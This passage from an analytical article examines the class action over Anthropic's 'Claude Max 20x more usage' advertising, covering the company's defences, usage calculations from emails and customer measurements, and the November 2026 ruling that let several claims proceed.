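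The shampoo comparison is partly unfair to the subscribers. A shopper only has to turn the bottle over, while a customer on the plans page has to open one help page and then find the link to another. But shampoo is cheap, and a person about to spend $200 a month has more reason to read the details first. The subscribers have to answer that a specific number gives people a reason to stop looking, because someone who has read "20x more usage" beside a monthly price believes they already know how much they are getting.

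## Anthropic's defence

Anthropic has said very little in public about the case. It declined to comment in June, The Next Web reported, and neither the company nor its lawyers immediately answered reporters after the November ruling. This account of its defence therefore relies on its August motion against Kahn's complaint, its September motion against the expanded one, and Tse's account of the second motion in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

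### More usage per session

Anthropic interprets "20x more usage than Pro" to mean that one five-hour session on Max 20x allows twenty times as much work as one session on Pro. Max delivers this, and the subscribers no longer dispute that it does.

Bonifacic (2026) noted in *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits* that Anthropic's website described the Pro plan in terms of usage per session. Five times Pro's usage ought then to be an amount per session too, since a comparison normally uses the same unit on both sides. Anyone upgrading from Pro would also have known about the five-hour limit from experience.

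The history of the plans also helps Anthropic. When it launched Max in April 2025, the session allowance was the only regular limit, so "5x" and "20x" could only apply to that. People who followed the product closely seem to have understood this. *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* (梦瑶, 2026), a report for the Chinese AI news outlet QbitAI, treated it as common knowledge that "20x" had originally meant twenty times Pro's allowance within a single five-hour window. But the report appeared in late October, after months of publicity about the lawsuit, and was written by a technology journalist rather than a typical buyer.

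The subscribers reply that the session figure is accurate but not what buyers have in mind. They can cite the same history, because before the weekly cap, a buyer who expected twenty times as much usage per month was also roughly right.

The customer whom Kahn quotes as feeling "cheated" wrote that Max 20x "just makes the 5-hour sessions longer". This helps Anthropic because the customer noticed the larger session allowance, as Anthropic would predict. It also helps Kahn, because the customer had evidently expected more from the upgrade, even after a year of using Max.

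The session multiplier also may not be exact. In October, SemiAnalysis tested two Max 20x accounts and found that they had different five-hour allowances. Unless Pro allowances vary in the same way, both accounts cannot have had twenty times Pro's allowance. But the subscribers had already filed their complaint in September, before the test.

The session reading now applies to fewer subscribers on the $200 plan, because the first stage of the October changes removed the five-hour limit for most existing subscribers, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). But the lawsuit concerns the earlier wording, and US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later correction to prove that the original was faulty.

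### The asterisk and the help pages

Anthropic also argues that confusion among buyers is unlikely to be widespread or reasonable, because it discloses on Claude.com that Max has both session and weekly limits. This argument draws on the reasonable consumer test, which asks whether a significant portion of the public, or of the customers an advertisement targets, could be misled while acting reasonably. Anthropic can win by showing either that few people misunderstood or that those who did had overlooked something a sensible buyer would have noticed.

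On one of the main sales pages, an asterisk after the words "more usage" leads to a note that usage limits apply. This helps Anthropic more than a general disclaimer at the foot of a page would, because the asterisk is next to the disputed phrase. A buyer who wondered what the limits were could find the per-session comparison on the help pages. Anthropic had also publicly announced the weekly cap months before Kahn bought either version of Max.

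The subscribers reply that customers can know a limit exists without knowing how high it is. Infobae pointed out that the asterisked note does not mention sessions. The help page does, but the subscribers compare it to the small print on the back of a shampoo bottle.

Shampoo is a slightly risky example. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over a shampoo labelled "Nature Fusion". The judges found those words ambiguous and held that the back label could clear up the ambiguity. However, in *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the same court had refused to let a company use the ingredients list to correct a misleading picture on the front of a package of children's fruit snacks.

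The help page therefore counts in Anthropic's favour only if an ordinary buyer would find "20x more usage" ambiguous and look for the period it covers. Otherwise, the disclosure comes too late. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Tse was unwilling to end the case because of a disclosure "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages.

It is hard to tell from the public evidence how widespread the confusion is. Kahn's complaint quotes four unhappy customers out of a class he estimates in the thousands. Anthropic can also point to its July 2025 estimate that the weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. A customer who never reaches the cap may have lost little, whatever they thought the multiplier meant. But that customer would have no reason to notice a misunderstanding, so a small number of complaints is poor evidence that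 buyers understood the offer.

### "Impermissible leaps"

In August, Anthropic told the court that Kahn could reach his interpretation only through "impermissible leaps", according to Mealey's. It argued that this also defeated his unfair competition claims. By this logic, if no reasonable buyer would read the advertisement as Kahn did, it makes little difference which consumer law he invokes.

The leaps are presumably the assumptions a buyer must add to the words on the sales page. Anthropic offers "20x more usage than Pro" at a monthly price. To reach Kahn's reading, the buyer must assume that "usage" means a total built up over time, that this total is counted over the billing month, and that the limits behind the asterisk leave the ratio unchanged. Anthropic wrote none of this on the page. In September it accused the subscribers of ignoring what its promises actually state, Berg reported.

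A monthly price does not always buy a fixed monthly quantity. Broadband customers, for example, pay by the month for speed, and someone who pays for a connection twenty times as fast does not usually assume that any download cap is twenty times as high. If Max is like a faster connection, the customer is buying the ability to do a lot of work in one sitting, and the weekly cap is separate.

But "speed" is plainly a rate, whereas "usage" sounds like an amount. A customer who reads that one plan has more usage than another will probably think of how much they can do before it runs out. Anthropic's reading also requires the buyer to assume a five-hour period. Monthly billing at least suggests a month, which is why Tse found the monthly reading plausible.

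Anthropic therefore gains little by appealing to the wording of its promises. The disputed phrase does not specify a time period, so both sides have to read one into it. Anthropic's better argument is that buyers can tell which period applies from the rest of its website.

### "Never promised" fixed usage

In its September motion, Anthropic also argued that it "never promised" fixed usage rates, a claim Berg put in the headline. Much of its communication with customers supports this. It sells Max by comparison with Pro, without promising any specific number of tokens, messages or hours, and its terms allow it to change the limits.

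Even the July 2025 emails, which provide the subscribers' best figures, contain several qualifications. Anthropic told Pro customers that "most" of them could expect 40 to 80 hours of work a week with Sonnet 4, one of its models at the time. It added that the amount would vary with factors such as the size of the customer's codebase (the program files Claude works on). The top of the range is twice the bottom, as it is for Sonnet on both Max plans. A subscriber who claimed to have bought exactly 80 hours a week would have a weak case.

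But the subscribers' claim does not depend on a fixed number of hours. They say Anthropic promised a ratio, which can stay the same while the limits change. Suppose Pro allowed 10 units of work a week and Max 20x allowed 200. If Anthropic ran short of computing power and cut Pro to 8 units, it could cut Max 20x to 160 and still offer twenty times as much, as they say it promised.

The argument works better against another part of the expanded complaint, in which the subscribers accused Anthropic of changing limits in the middle of a billing period. They said this breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other party of a contract's benefits. Whether customers had bought a fixed amount matters a good deal to that claim.

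### Whether Max 20x saves 50%

Anthropic's "Save 50%" label is correct on the session reading. Let one unit be Pro's allowance, for a session in the third column and for a week in the fifth. Dividing each plan's monthly price by its number of units gives:

| Plan | Monthly price | Units per session | Price per session unit | Units per week, October 2026 | Price per weekly unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
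| Pro | $20 | 1 | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | $20 | 5 | $20 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | $10 | 10 | $20 |

By the session, only the largest plan has a discount. If the label came from this calculation, Anthropic did not invent the saving.

However, the discount applies only to customers who stay below the weekly cap. A programmer who fills two sessions a week gets four times as much work from Max 20x as from Max 5x for twice the price, so each unit of work costs 50% less.

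A customer who uses the whole weekly allowance gets no such saving, because at the weekly multipliers Anthropic now publishes (used in the last two columns), twice the price buys twice the work.

Kahn's own calculation, based on the July 2025 emails, is even less favourable to the discount label. He estimated that an hour of Sonnet 4 cost 8 to 16 cents on Max 5x and 9 to 19 cents on Max 20x. On those figures, a customer who used the full weekly allowance would pay slightly more per hour on Max 20x, the plan with the discount label.

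The heaviest users are therefore the most likely to save nothing, and they are also the obvious market for a $200 plan. Anthropic can say the label is true for many subscribers, but it would have to explain why buyers should have known that the saving depended on how much they used Claude.

### Arguments about the CLRA

Anthropic made two further arguments that apply only to the CLRA claim. Either could defeat that claim even if the "20x" advertising had misled every buyer.

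First, Anthropic argued that Max subscriptions are neither goods nor services as the CLRA defines them. California passed the Act in 1970, and its definition of goods covers tangible things, so it does not easily cover access to a language model over the internet. "Services", the word Anthropic uses in its own terms, describes the subscriptions more naturally.

Second, Anthropic argued that Kahn and Smith do not meet the Act's requirement of personal use. This is a more serious objection to a lawsuit about a programming tool, because a freelance developer can subscribe to Max as an individual and use it to write software for clients. Tse did not accept Kahn's bare statement that his use was personal, but did accept Smith's coursework as personal use.

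## How much more usage Max subscribers get

By Anthropic's estimates, when it introduced the weekly cap in 2025, Max 20x gave about six times as much weekly usage as Pro, and Max 5x gave three and a half times as much. Anthropic now puts the figures at ten times for Max 20x and five times for Max 5x. The multipliers for the period in between, when Kahn was paying for the plans, are harder to work out because Anthropic's sales pages didn't give a weekly multiplier then.

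### The hours in the July 2025 emails

Kahn calculated his multipliers from the weekly hours in Anthropic's three July 2025 emails. All three emails gave hours for Sonnet 4, and the two Max emails also gave hours for Opus 4, which was more powerful. In *Kahn v. Anthropic* (2026), his complaint, Kahn set the Sonnet figures beside the hours that the plan names would imply:

| Plan | Opus 4, hours a week | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Sonnet 4 hours implied by the plan name |
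|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Not given | 40–80 | 40–80 |
| Max 5x | 15–35 | 140–280 | 200–400 |
| Max 20x | 24–40 | 240–480 | 800–1,600 |

For Sonnet, Max 5x gives 3.5 times as many hours as Pro at both ends of the range (140 ÷ 40 and 280 ÷ 80), and Max 20x gives 6 times as many (240 ÷ 40 and 480 ÷ 80). Max 20x therefore gives about 1.7 times as many hours as Max 5x, although the names imply four times. For Opus, Max 20x gives 1.6 times as many hours as Max 5x at the bottom of the range (24 ÷ 15) and only 1.1 times as many at the top (40 ÷ 35).

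Kahn compares the bottom of each plan's range with the bottom of the others, and the top with the top. That is reasonable if the same customer would be at the same point in the range on every plan, but Anthropic did not say so. A Max 5x customer with 280 hours has seven times as many as a Pro customer with 40, so the emails could be consistent with a fivefold increase. They are not consistent with a twentyfold increase, because the highest possible ratio of Max 20x to Pro hours is 12 (480 to 40). The highest ratio of Max 20x to Max 5x hours is 3.4 (480 to 140), less than the four that the plan names imply. The emails are therefore much better evidence against "20x" than against "5x".

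KnowTechie's *Anthropic rolls out weekly limits for Claude users* made this comparison before Kahn did. The article, published before the caps took effect, listed the hours for all three plans and described the $200 plan as closer to six times Pro. But it limited this to usage "measured in hours" and suggested that Anthropic might be counting tokens or computing power instead.

### The price of an hour

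To test the "Save 50%" label, Kahn divides each plan's monthly price by its weekly hours times 4.3, roughly the number of weeks in a month. At the bottom of the Max 20x range, for example, 240 hours a week comes to 1,032 hours a month, and $200 divided by 1,032 is about 19 cents. Rounded to the nearest cent, his method gives:

| Plan | Price of an hour of Sonnet 4 | Price of an hour of Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
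| Pro ($17–$20) | $0.05–$0.12 | Unknown |
| Max 5x ($100) | $0.08–$0.17 | $0.66–$1.55 |
| Max 20x ($200) | $0.10–$0.19 | $1.16–$1.94 |

Kahn drops fractions of a cent instead of rounding, so several of his figures are a cent lower.

At the same point in each plan's range of weekly hours, a Max 20x customer pays 17% more for an hour of Sonnet than a Max 5x customer, and between 25% and 75% more for an hour of Opus. Max 20x would have had to provide 560 to 1,120 hours of Sonnet a week to halve the hourly price Max 5x customers pay. Max 20x does provide the discount if usage is measured by session, but Kahn measures it by week.

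An hour of Sonnet costs 43% more on Max 5x and 67% more on Max 20x than on Pro at $20. The gap is wider at Pro's $17 price, but that price requires annual billing, which Anthropic does not offer on Max.

All these prices apply only to a customer who uses every available hour. Someone who works with Sonnet for 20 hours a week pays about 23 cents an hour on Pro and $2.33 on Max 20x, because the monthly fee is ten times as high. Kahn's table is useful for checking the discount on a full weekly allowance, but not for working out what a typical subscriber pays for an hour of work.

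### Where "six to eight times" comes from

Near the beginning of his complaint, Kahn writes that Max 20x delivers "just six to eight times the usage of Pro". The sixfold figure fits the Sonnet hours, and the eightfold figure comes from Opus. Anthropic left Opus out of the Pro email, so Kahn assumed that Pro provided one fifth of the Opus hours on Max 5x, or 3 to 7 hours a week. Dividing the Max 20x hours by that estimate gives 8 at the bottom of the range (24 ÷ 3) and 5.7 at the top (40 ÷ 7), which he rounds to six.

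Kahn's assumption that Pro had a fifth of the Max 5x hours contradicts his claim that Max 5x gave 3.5 times as much usage as Pro. At that ratio, Pro would have had about 4.3 to 10 hours of Opus, and Max 20x would have given 4 to 5.6 times as much. Kahn may have wanted to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, since his assumption makes Max 20x look better. But the figure of eight times depends on that assumption, and Anthropic's lawyers could fairly point out that he disputes it himself.

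The Opus hours are also a poor guide to a plan's total usage because they presumably reflect the separate weekly limit on Opus 4, not the overall cap. Anthropic could have kept the Opus limits on the two Max plans close together to protect scarce computing capacity while giving Max 20x far more usage overall. The Sonnet hours are probably a better guide to the overall cap. But a programmer who bought Max 20x mainly to use Opus would have cared more about the Opus limit, and the extra $100 a month bought only five to nine more hours of Opus a week.

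### What an hour of Sonnet measures

A week has 168 hours, but the estimate for Max 20x is 240 to 480 hours a week. In a footnote, Kahn explains that customers can run several copies of Claude Code at once, so three copies working for one hour presumably use three hours of the allowance. Using all 480 hours would take almost three copies running day and night. Someone who works a 40-hour week would need six to twelve copies running the whole time to use 240 to 480 hours.

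An hour is also an imprecise measure of computing. Claude Code can use many times as many tokens in an hour when reading through a large codebase as when making small edits. This could affect Kahn's ratios if customers on the three plans do different work, and people who pay $200 a month may well give Claude heavier jobs than people who pay $20. In that case, if Anthropic based each estimate on how that plan's customers worked, the ratio of hours would be lower than the ratio of computing.

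If an average hour on Max 20x used two thirds more computing than an average hour on Pro, six times as many hours would use ten times as much computing, which is the weekly multiplier Anthropic publishes today. For the multiplier to reach twenty, an average Max 20x hour would have to use more than three times as much computing as an average Pro hour. Anthropic has not publicly explained how it made the estimates, so the subscribers would presumably ask about that in discovery.

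The emails also predate Kahn's purchases, by more than five months for Max 5x and almost nine months for Max 20x. By then, Anthropic had released newer models, and it changed the limits again that spring. The emails are therefore stronger evidence of how Anthropic first set the weekly caps, and of what it knew about them, than of how much usage Kahn received in 2026.

### Measurements by customers

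Alex Dobrushskiy, a developer, made the most useful outside measurement about two months before Kahn upgraded to Max 20x. His program, Botfarm, hands out programming jobs to copies of Claude Code, and it checked how full his usage bars were about once a minute. In late February 2026 he moved from Max 5x to Max 20x, which let him compare the two plans.

Anthropic shows usage only as a percentage, so Dobrushskiy needed another unit. He used the price that developers would pay for the same work by the token. If $50 worth of work fills a tenth of the weekly bar, for example, the whole weekly cap is worth $500. Dobrushskiy, in *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)*, wrote that he had tracked 80 coding tasks in this way. Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* gives the results:

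| | Max 5x | Max 20x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weekly cap | About $523 | About $1,100 | 2.1 |
| Value over a month | About $2,250 | About $4,730 | 2.1 |

Dobrushskiy also compared the session limit with the weekly cap on each plan, and this second method gave the same ratio.

His measurement has some advantages over the hours in the emails. The value of the tokens reflects the amount of computing better than the time a job takes does, and one person used both plans for the same kind of work. But he had only one account, and the comparison covered only a few days on the $200 plan. Anthropic may also weigh tokens differently when it counts them against a subscriber's allowance than when it charges developers for them. Botfarm describes the dollar amounts as lower bounds. Dobrushskiy compared only the two Max plans, so his results cannot show whether they gave five and twenty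 times as much usage as Pro.

Dobrushskiy's figures differ from Kahn's on the value of the upgrade. Kahn calculated that Max 20x gave 1.7 times the weekly usage of Max 5x, which made it more expensive per hour. Dobrushskiy calculated that it gave 2.1 times as much, which made it slightly cheaper. A customer who used the full weekly cap would have paid 4.4 cents for each dollar's worth of work on Max 5x and 4.2 cents on Max 20x, a saving of about 5%, well below the advertised 50%.

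Dobrushskiy also found that both plans gave computing worth 20 to 22 times their price. This figure compares a subscription with per-token prices, so it is unrelated to the "20x" in the plan's name, which compares Max with Pro. Max could therefore be a bargain for a heavy user even if it gave much less than Anthropic had advertised. Botfarm puts the break-even point at about $25 of work a week for Max 5x and about $50 for Max 20x. The comparison with per-token prices might be more useful than the multipliers to someone deciding whether to subscribe, but it does not help Anthropic much in court, because the subscribers compare what they received with what they say Anthropic promised.

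Kahn quotes a ccusage estimate of 1.4 to 2.5 times. His own figure falls within that range, as does Dobrushskiy's. The estimate is undated, and Kahn does not describe the jobs it is based on.

Measurements from one account may not apply to others. When SemiAnalysis tested two Max 20x accounts in October, one had a weekly cap about a fifth smaller than the other's. If caps already varied that much in February, Dobrushskiy could have gotten 1.7, the same as Kahn's figure, instead of 2.1 by using an account with a smaller cap.

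### How the estimates compare

Infobae reported that the weekly limits did not change when Anthropic renamed the plans in October, so Max 20x must already have had its 10x allowance under the old name. It is unclear for how long.

| Date | Basis | Max 5x compared with Pro | Max 20x compared with Pro | Max 20x compared with Max 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic's emails (hours of Sonnet 4) | 3.5 | 6 | 1.7 |
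| February–March 2026 | Dobrushskiy (value of work) | Not measured | Not measured | 2.1 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's published multipliers | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The last column is nearly the same for all three estimates, which suggest that Max 20x, at twice the price of Max 5x, gave customers roughly twice the weekly usage. The subscribers' case against the "Save 50%" label therefore does not depend on the emails alone, at least for customers who use their whole weekly allowance.

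The comparisons with Pro are less certain. If Max 5x gave five times Pro's weekly usage when Kahn bought it in January, he got what he says Anthropic promised on that plan and has little basis for complaint about it. Max 20x would then have given about ten times as much as Pro, half of what he expected. If Max 5x gave only 3.5 times as much as Pro, Max 20x would have given about seven times as much, by Dobrushskiy's ratio. Max 20x falls well short of twenty times in either case, but which Max 5x figure is right matters a good deal to anyone who bought only that $100 plan.

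Max usage of Fable can't be expressed as a multiple of Pro usage, because the Pro allowance does not include Fable. Anthropic has also added monthly credits that customers can spend on building their own software with Claude. The credits equal the price of the subscription, $100 on the cheaper Max plan and $200 on the other. But they are separate from the usage limits, and Anthropic labels them as new, so they have little bearing on what Kahn bought.

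### One session and 15% of the week

In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, Kahn reports that a full session on Max 20x could use 15% of his weekly allowance, the only measurement of his own that he gives. At that rate, the allowance would cover about 6.7 full sessions (100 ÷ 15), a fifth of the 33.6 five-hour sessions that fit in a week (168 ÷ 5).

Kahn's 15% figure does not by itself show that Max 20x gave less than twenty times Pro's weekly usage, because that also depends on how much of Pro's weekly cap a full Pro session used. If that was also 15%, Max 20x would have given exactly twenty times as much per week as well as per session.

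The comparison takes a little algebra. Let Pro's session allowance be 1 unit, and let *p* be the share of the weekly cap that a full Pro session uses. Pro's weekly cap is then 1 ÷ *p* units. A full session on Max 20x is 20 units, and if it uses a share *m* of the weekly cap, that cap is 20 ÷ *m* units. Dividing the second cap by the first gives the weekly ratio between the plans:

weekly ratio = 20 × *p* ÷ *m*

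With Kahn's 15% as *m*, the result depends entirely on Pro:

| Share of Pro's weekly cap used by one full session | Full Pro sessions in a week | Weekly usage of Max 20x compared with Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 22.2 | 6 times |
| 7.5% | 13.3 | 10 times |
| 10% | 10 | 13.3 times |
| 15% | 6.7 | 20 times |

The multiplier of six from the emails is right only if a full Pro session uses just 4.5% of the weekly cap. Kahn was on Pro for six months, including more than four with a weekly cap, but his complaint doesn't include this percentage. Anthropic can presumably find the answer in its records. Two customers, one on Pro and one on Max 20x, could also get a rough answer by each using up one session and comparing how far their weekly bars moved.

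They would have to do it at about the same time, because a full session could use a much larger share of the weekly limit after Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits in May 2026. Anthropic also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for Pro and Max customers, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The doubling applied to both Pro and Max, so it should not have changed the ratio between them, but comparing a Pro percentage from March with a Max percentage from June would be misleading. Kahn says only that he reached the weekly limits within weeks of upgrading on 21 April, so his 15% figure could date from before or after the change.

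It may also be specific to his account. SemiAnalysis tested two accounts, and the one with the smaller weekly cap also had a five-hour allowance about 19% larger. A full session therefore used about one and a half times as large a share of the weekly cap on that account as on the other, for example 15% instead of 10%.

Kahn's percentage is also hard to reconcile with the hours in the emails. If the weekly cap on Max 20x was still worth 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4, 15% of it was 36 to 72 hours. To use that much in a five-hour session, Kahn would have had to run 7 to 14 copies of Claude Code at once, without a break. He describes using Claude Code extensively, but mentions nothing on that scale. An hour of his work in 2026 probably used much more of the allowance than an hour of Sonnet 4 did in Anthropic's estimates. That is another reason to be careful about applying the 2025 hours to his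 purchases.

### When a subscriber would notice the difference

The weekly ratio compares the most that customers can do on each plan. Many people never used up Pro's weekly cap, and for them Max 20x could increase the available usage by more than six or ten times. Suppose that Kahn's 15% is typical and that the weekly ratio is ten. In units of one full Pro session, Pro's weekly cap is then 13.3 and that of Max 20x is 133. The increase depends on how many sessions the customer fills:

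| Full sessions a week | Usage on Pro | Usage on Max 20x | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 20 times |
| 8 | 8 | 133 | 17 times |
| 10 | 10 | 133 | 13 times |
| 14 | 13.3 | 133 | 10 times |

A customer who used to fill one Pro session every weekday could do twenty times as much work on Max 20x. Someone who filled two every weekday could do about thirteen times as much. The increase would fall to ten times only for someone who filled about two sessions every day, including weekends. If the weekly ratio were six, Pro's cap would be higher, and a customer would have to fill more than three Pro sessions every day before the increase fell to six times.

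This helps Anthropic, because "20x" could be accurate over a whole week for customers who filled up to six sessions. The subscribers can answer that the sales page did not make the multiplier depend on how customers spread out their work. Kahn does not say how many sessions he filled each week on Pro, so his own increase cannot be calculated from his complaint.

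## How the judge ruled in November 2026

On a motion to dismiss, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had to take the subscribers' numbers as true, so he did not have to choose between these estimates. He cited their ratios for Sonnet 4, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). The main remaining question was whether an ordinary buyer could reasonably take "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" to cover more than a single five-hour session, and Tse decided that a buyer could.

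Federal magistrate judges can dismiss whole claims only if all the parties agree to let them run the case, so both sides presumably agreed to let Tse run this one.

### The reasonable consumer test

The reasonable consumer test comes from the California state courts. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a case about advertisements for the painkiller Aleve, an appeals court asked whether the advertising would probably mislead a significant portion of reasonable customers, rather than judging it by its effect on the least sophisticated buyers. Courts apply this test to claims under the CLRA, the FAL and the UCL.

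An advertisement also has to be specific enough to be true or false. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), another California appeal court treated a satellite television company's description of its picture as "crystal clear" as an ordinary boast. But it let the plaintiffs pursue claims over the company's statements about how many channels customers would get and how many days the on-screen programme guide would cover. "20x more usage" is much closer to the statement about channels than to the boast about picture quality.

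The harder question in the Anthropic case is when a company can rely on an explanation that it put somewhere else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has dealt with this several times, and its decisions bind Tse:

| Decision | Advertising | Where the explanation was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeman v. Time* (1995) | A sweepstakes mailing that seemed to announce a winner in large type | The same mailing, in smaller type | Claims dismissed |
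| *Williams v. Gerber* (2008) | Pictures of fruit on a snack without juice from those fruits | The ingredients list on the side | Claims allowed |
| *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023) | "Nature Fusion" shampoo | The back label | Claims dismissed |
| *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024) | "Plant-based" baby wipes with synthetic ingredients | The back label | Claims allowed |
| *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024) | The same wipes in packages with an asterisk after the claim | A note on the front giving the figure "70%+ by weight" | Claims dismissed |

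The results depend largely on whether the main statement is ambiguous. If it isn't, the company can't rely on an explanation elsewhere to have the case dismissed. In *Whiteside*, the judges added that a label is ambiguous only if buyers would need more information before reasonably concluding that it makes a particular claim, and that having two possible meanings is not enough.

"20x more usage" can refer to a session, a week or a month, but under *Whiteside*, having multiple possible meanings is not enough to let Anthropic rely on its help pages.

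### Why Tse found the monthly reading plausible

Anthropic bills Max customers by the month, so Tse considered it reasonable for them to expect five or twenty times as much usage over the month, Infobae reported. He did not find that most buyers understand the offer this way, or that the monthly reading is better than Anthropic's. He did not need to, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Starr v. Baca* (2011) that a complaint survives if both sides offer plausible explanations. Anthropic therefore had to show that the subscribers' reading was unreasonable, and it did little to help its case by showing that its own was reasonable.

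Monthly billing also helps the subscribers by making the "20x" claim less ambiguous. If Anthropic sold Max for a single payment with no set period, buyers would have much more reason to ask how long the "20x" lasted.

The best objection to this part of the ruling is probably that many Max buyers, like Kahn, already know about sessions from using Pro. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar objection in *Moore v. Trader Joe's* (2021), when it upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey" that bees had made partly from other flowers. The judges reasoned that people who buy an unusual specialty product tend to take more care than everyday shoppers, and would know that a beekeeper can't control where bees feed. Anthropic could argue that people who pay $200 a month for a programming assistant are similarly careful and informed.

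But those buyers may still not know that "20x" applies only to the session limit, and other buyers have never used Pro. Evidence about who buys Max and what they know at the time could strengthen Anthropic's objection later in the case, but Tse had only the complaint and the web pages to consider.

### Two hyperlinks and an asterisk

The help page that explains the session basis did not persuade Tse. He wrote that it was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages", in a passage Constantin quoted. This matches the route Kahn described in June. Tse added that customers did not need to visit the help page to subscribe.

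The Federal Trade Commission gave advertisers similar advice in a 2013 guide to online disclosures. It said advertisers should put a disclosure that is integral to a claim on the same page, right beside the claim, rather than rely on a link. The guide does not bind a court in a private lawsuit, but it shows that Tse was not holding websites to an unusual standard.

Tse wrote that Anthropic might be able to use the help page in its defence later, Infobae reported. How much the page helps could depend on whether Anthropic's records show that many buyers opened it before paying. If a third did, for example, it would be hard to call the explanation remote, but if only one in a hundred did, the subscribers' comparison with the back of a shampoo bottle would seem to understate how remote it was.

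Anthropic may also be able to show that some buyers could have learned from the pricing page that the multiplier applied per session, as Diario TI did in September. It would still have to explain why a reasonable buyer would keep reading after seeing the price and the multiplier.

The asterisk on one of the sales pages did not help Anthropic either, because the note about usage limits does not mention sessions. In *Whiteside*, the manufacturer of the baby wipes won on the packages with an asterisk because the note on the front showed how much of the "plant-based" wipe came from plants. Anthropic's note discloses a limit but not the period the multiplier covers.

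Anthropic could have avoided most of this dispute by adding "per session" to the pages that Kahn and Smith used. Another of its sales pages was already offering "20x more usage per session than Pro" in July 2025. With that wording, Kahn and Smith's monthly reading would have contradicted the advertisement, and Tse would probably have had little reason to let the case continue.

Atkins reported that the judge wrote, "the advertising in question is plausibly misleading, so the case will move forward". "Plausibly" is a legal term here. The Supreme Court explained in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a plausible claim must be more than merely possible but does not have to be probable. A judge could therefore call an advertisement plausibly misleading and still expect the company to win at trial.

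### Which claims survived

The finding about the advertising did not carry every claim through. Tse treated the two subscribers alike except under the CLRA:

| Claim | Kahn | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| CLRA | Dismissed | Proceeds |
| FAL | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| UCL | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Duty of good faith | Dismissed | Dismissed |

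The good-faith claim concerned changes to usage limits during a billing period, which Anthropic's terms allow.

### Negligent misrepresentation

To win on negligent misrepresentation in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement about an important fact, had no reasonable grounds for believing it, and meant people to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have relied on the statement with good reason and lost something as a result. Tse accepted the monthly reading as plausible, which made Anthropic's statement plausibly false. The July 2025 emails are the subscribers' best evidence that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds for making it.

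One difficulty is that this kind of claim covers statements about existing facts, not promises about the future. A California appeal court made this distinction in *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), in which a driver said her insurer had broken a promise to pay for repairs. Anthropic could argue that "20x more usage" is a prediction about what a customer will be able to do over the coming month. The subscribers would answer that it describes the plan as it stood on the day of sale, when Anthropic had already set the weekly caps.

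In their contract claim, the subscribers treat the same words as a promise. Federal procedure lets plaintiffs bring alternative claims even if they are inconsistent. But the subscribers may eventually have to decide which claim to emphasise to a jury.

### Breach of contract

An advertisement is not usually part of a contract, so customers suing over a broken promise normally have to find that promise in the terms they accepted. Anthropic argued that its terms do not contain the multipliers and that it "never promised" fixed usage rates.

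Anthropic's own wording helped the subscribers overcome this. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) open by calling themselves "a contract between you and Anthropic" and refer customers to the ordering process for the details of a subscription. Tse concluded that the contract may therefore include the sales pages, Infobae reported. Those pages show customers the price, the billing period and the multiplier together, so it would be odd for the contract to include the price but not the multiplier.

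This version of the terms took effect on 8 October 2025, before both of the Max purchases that Kahn lists in his June complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026). Customers who subscribed in the first months of Max accepted an earlier version, and their contract claims may depend on whether that version also referred to the ordering process.

Bringing the sales pages into the contract also has a disadvantage for the subscribers, because everything else on those pages comes in too, including the asterisk and the note about usage limits. Anthropic could also argue that the help pages linked from the note are part of the ordering process, which would bring the session explanation into the contract. The subscribers would presumably reply that nobody has to open those pages to place an order, a point Tse accepted about the advertising.

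If the wording remains unclear after both sides have presented their evidence, a rule in California's Civil Code may favour the subscribers. The rule lets courts interpret an uncertain term against the party that caused the uncertainty, usually the one that wrote the contract. Anthropic wrote both the terms and the sales pages. But courts treat this rule as a last resort, after considering the wording, the circumstances and how both sides behaved.

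The contract claim does not require personal use, so Kahn can pursue it even if he writes software for a living.

### Personal and commercial use under the CLRA

The CLRA protects people who buy goods or services "for personal, family, or household purposes". Anthropic argued that neither Kahn nor Smith had shown such a purpose. Tse agreed about Kahn, who had said only that he used Claude Code for programming tasks. Tse noted that Kahn might be developing software to sell.

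Kahn's own account of the limits gives some reason to doubt that he bought Max as a consumer in the legal sense. In a passage quoted by Quartz (2026), he listed "halt his work" as one of his choices on reaching them. People use "work" for hobbies as well as jobs, but someone who pays extra on top of a $200 subscription to finish a project might well expect to earn something from it. According to Quartz, he started with casual personal use and later turned to heavy coding work. If that is right, he may have bought Pro as a consumer and Max as something closer to a business customer.

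Smith's claim survived because he described his university work and other projects more specifically, and because Tse held that educational use is not the same as commercial use. This seems right. A computer-science degree may well lead to a better-paid job, but if the hope of future earnings made a purchase commercial, most students would lose the Act's protection whenever they bought a laptop or a textbook.

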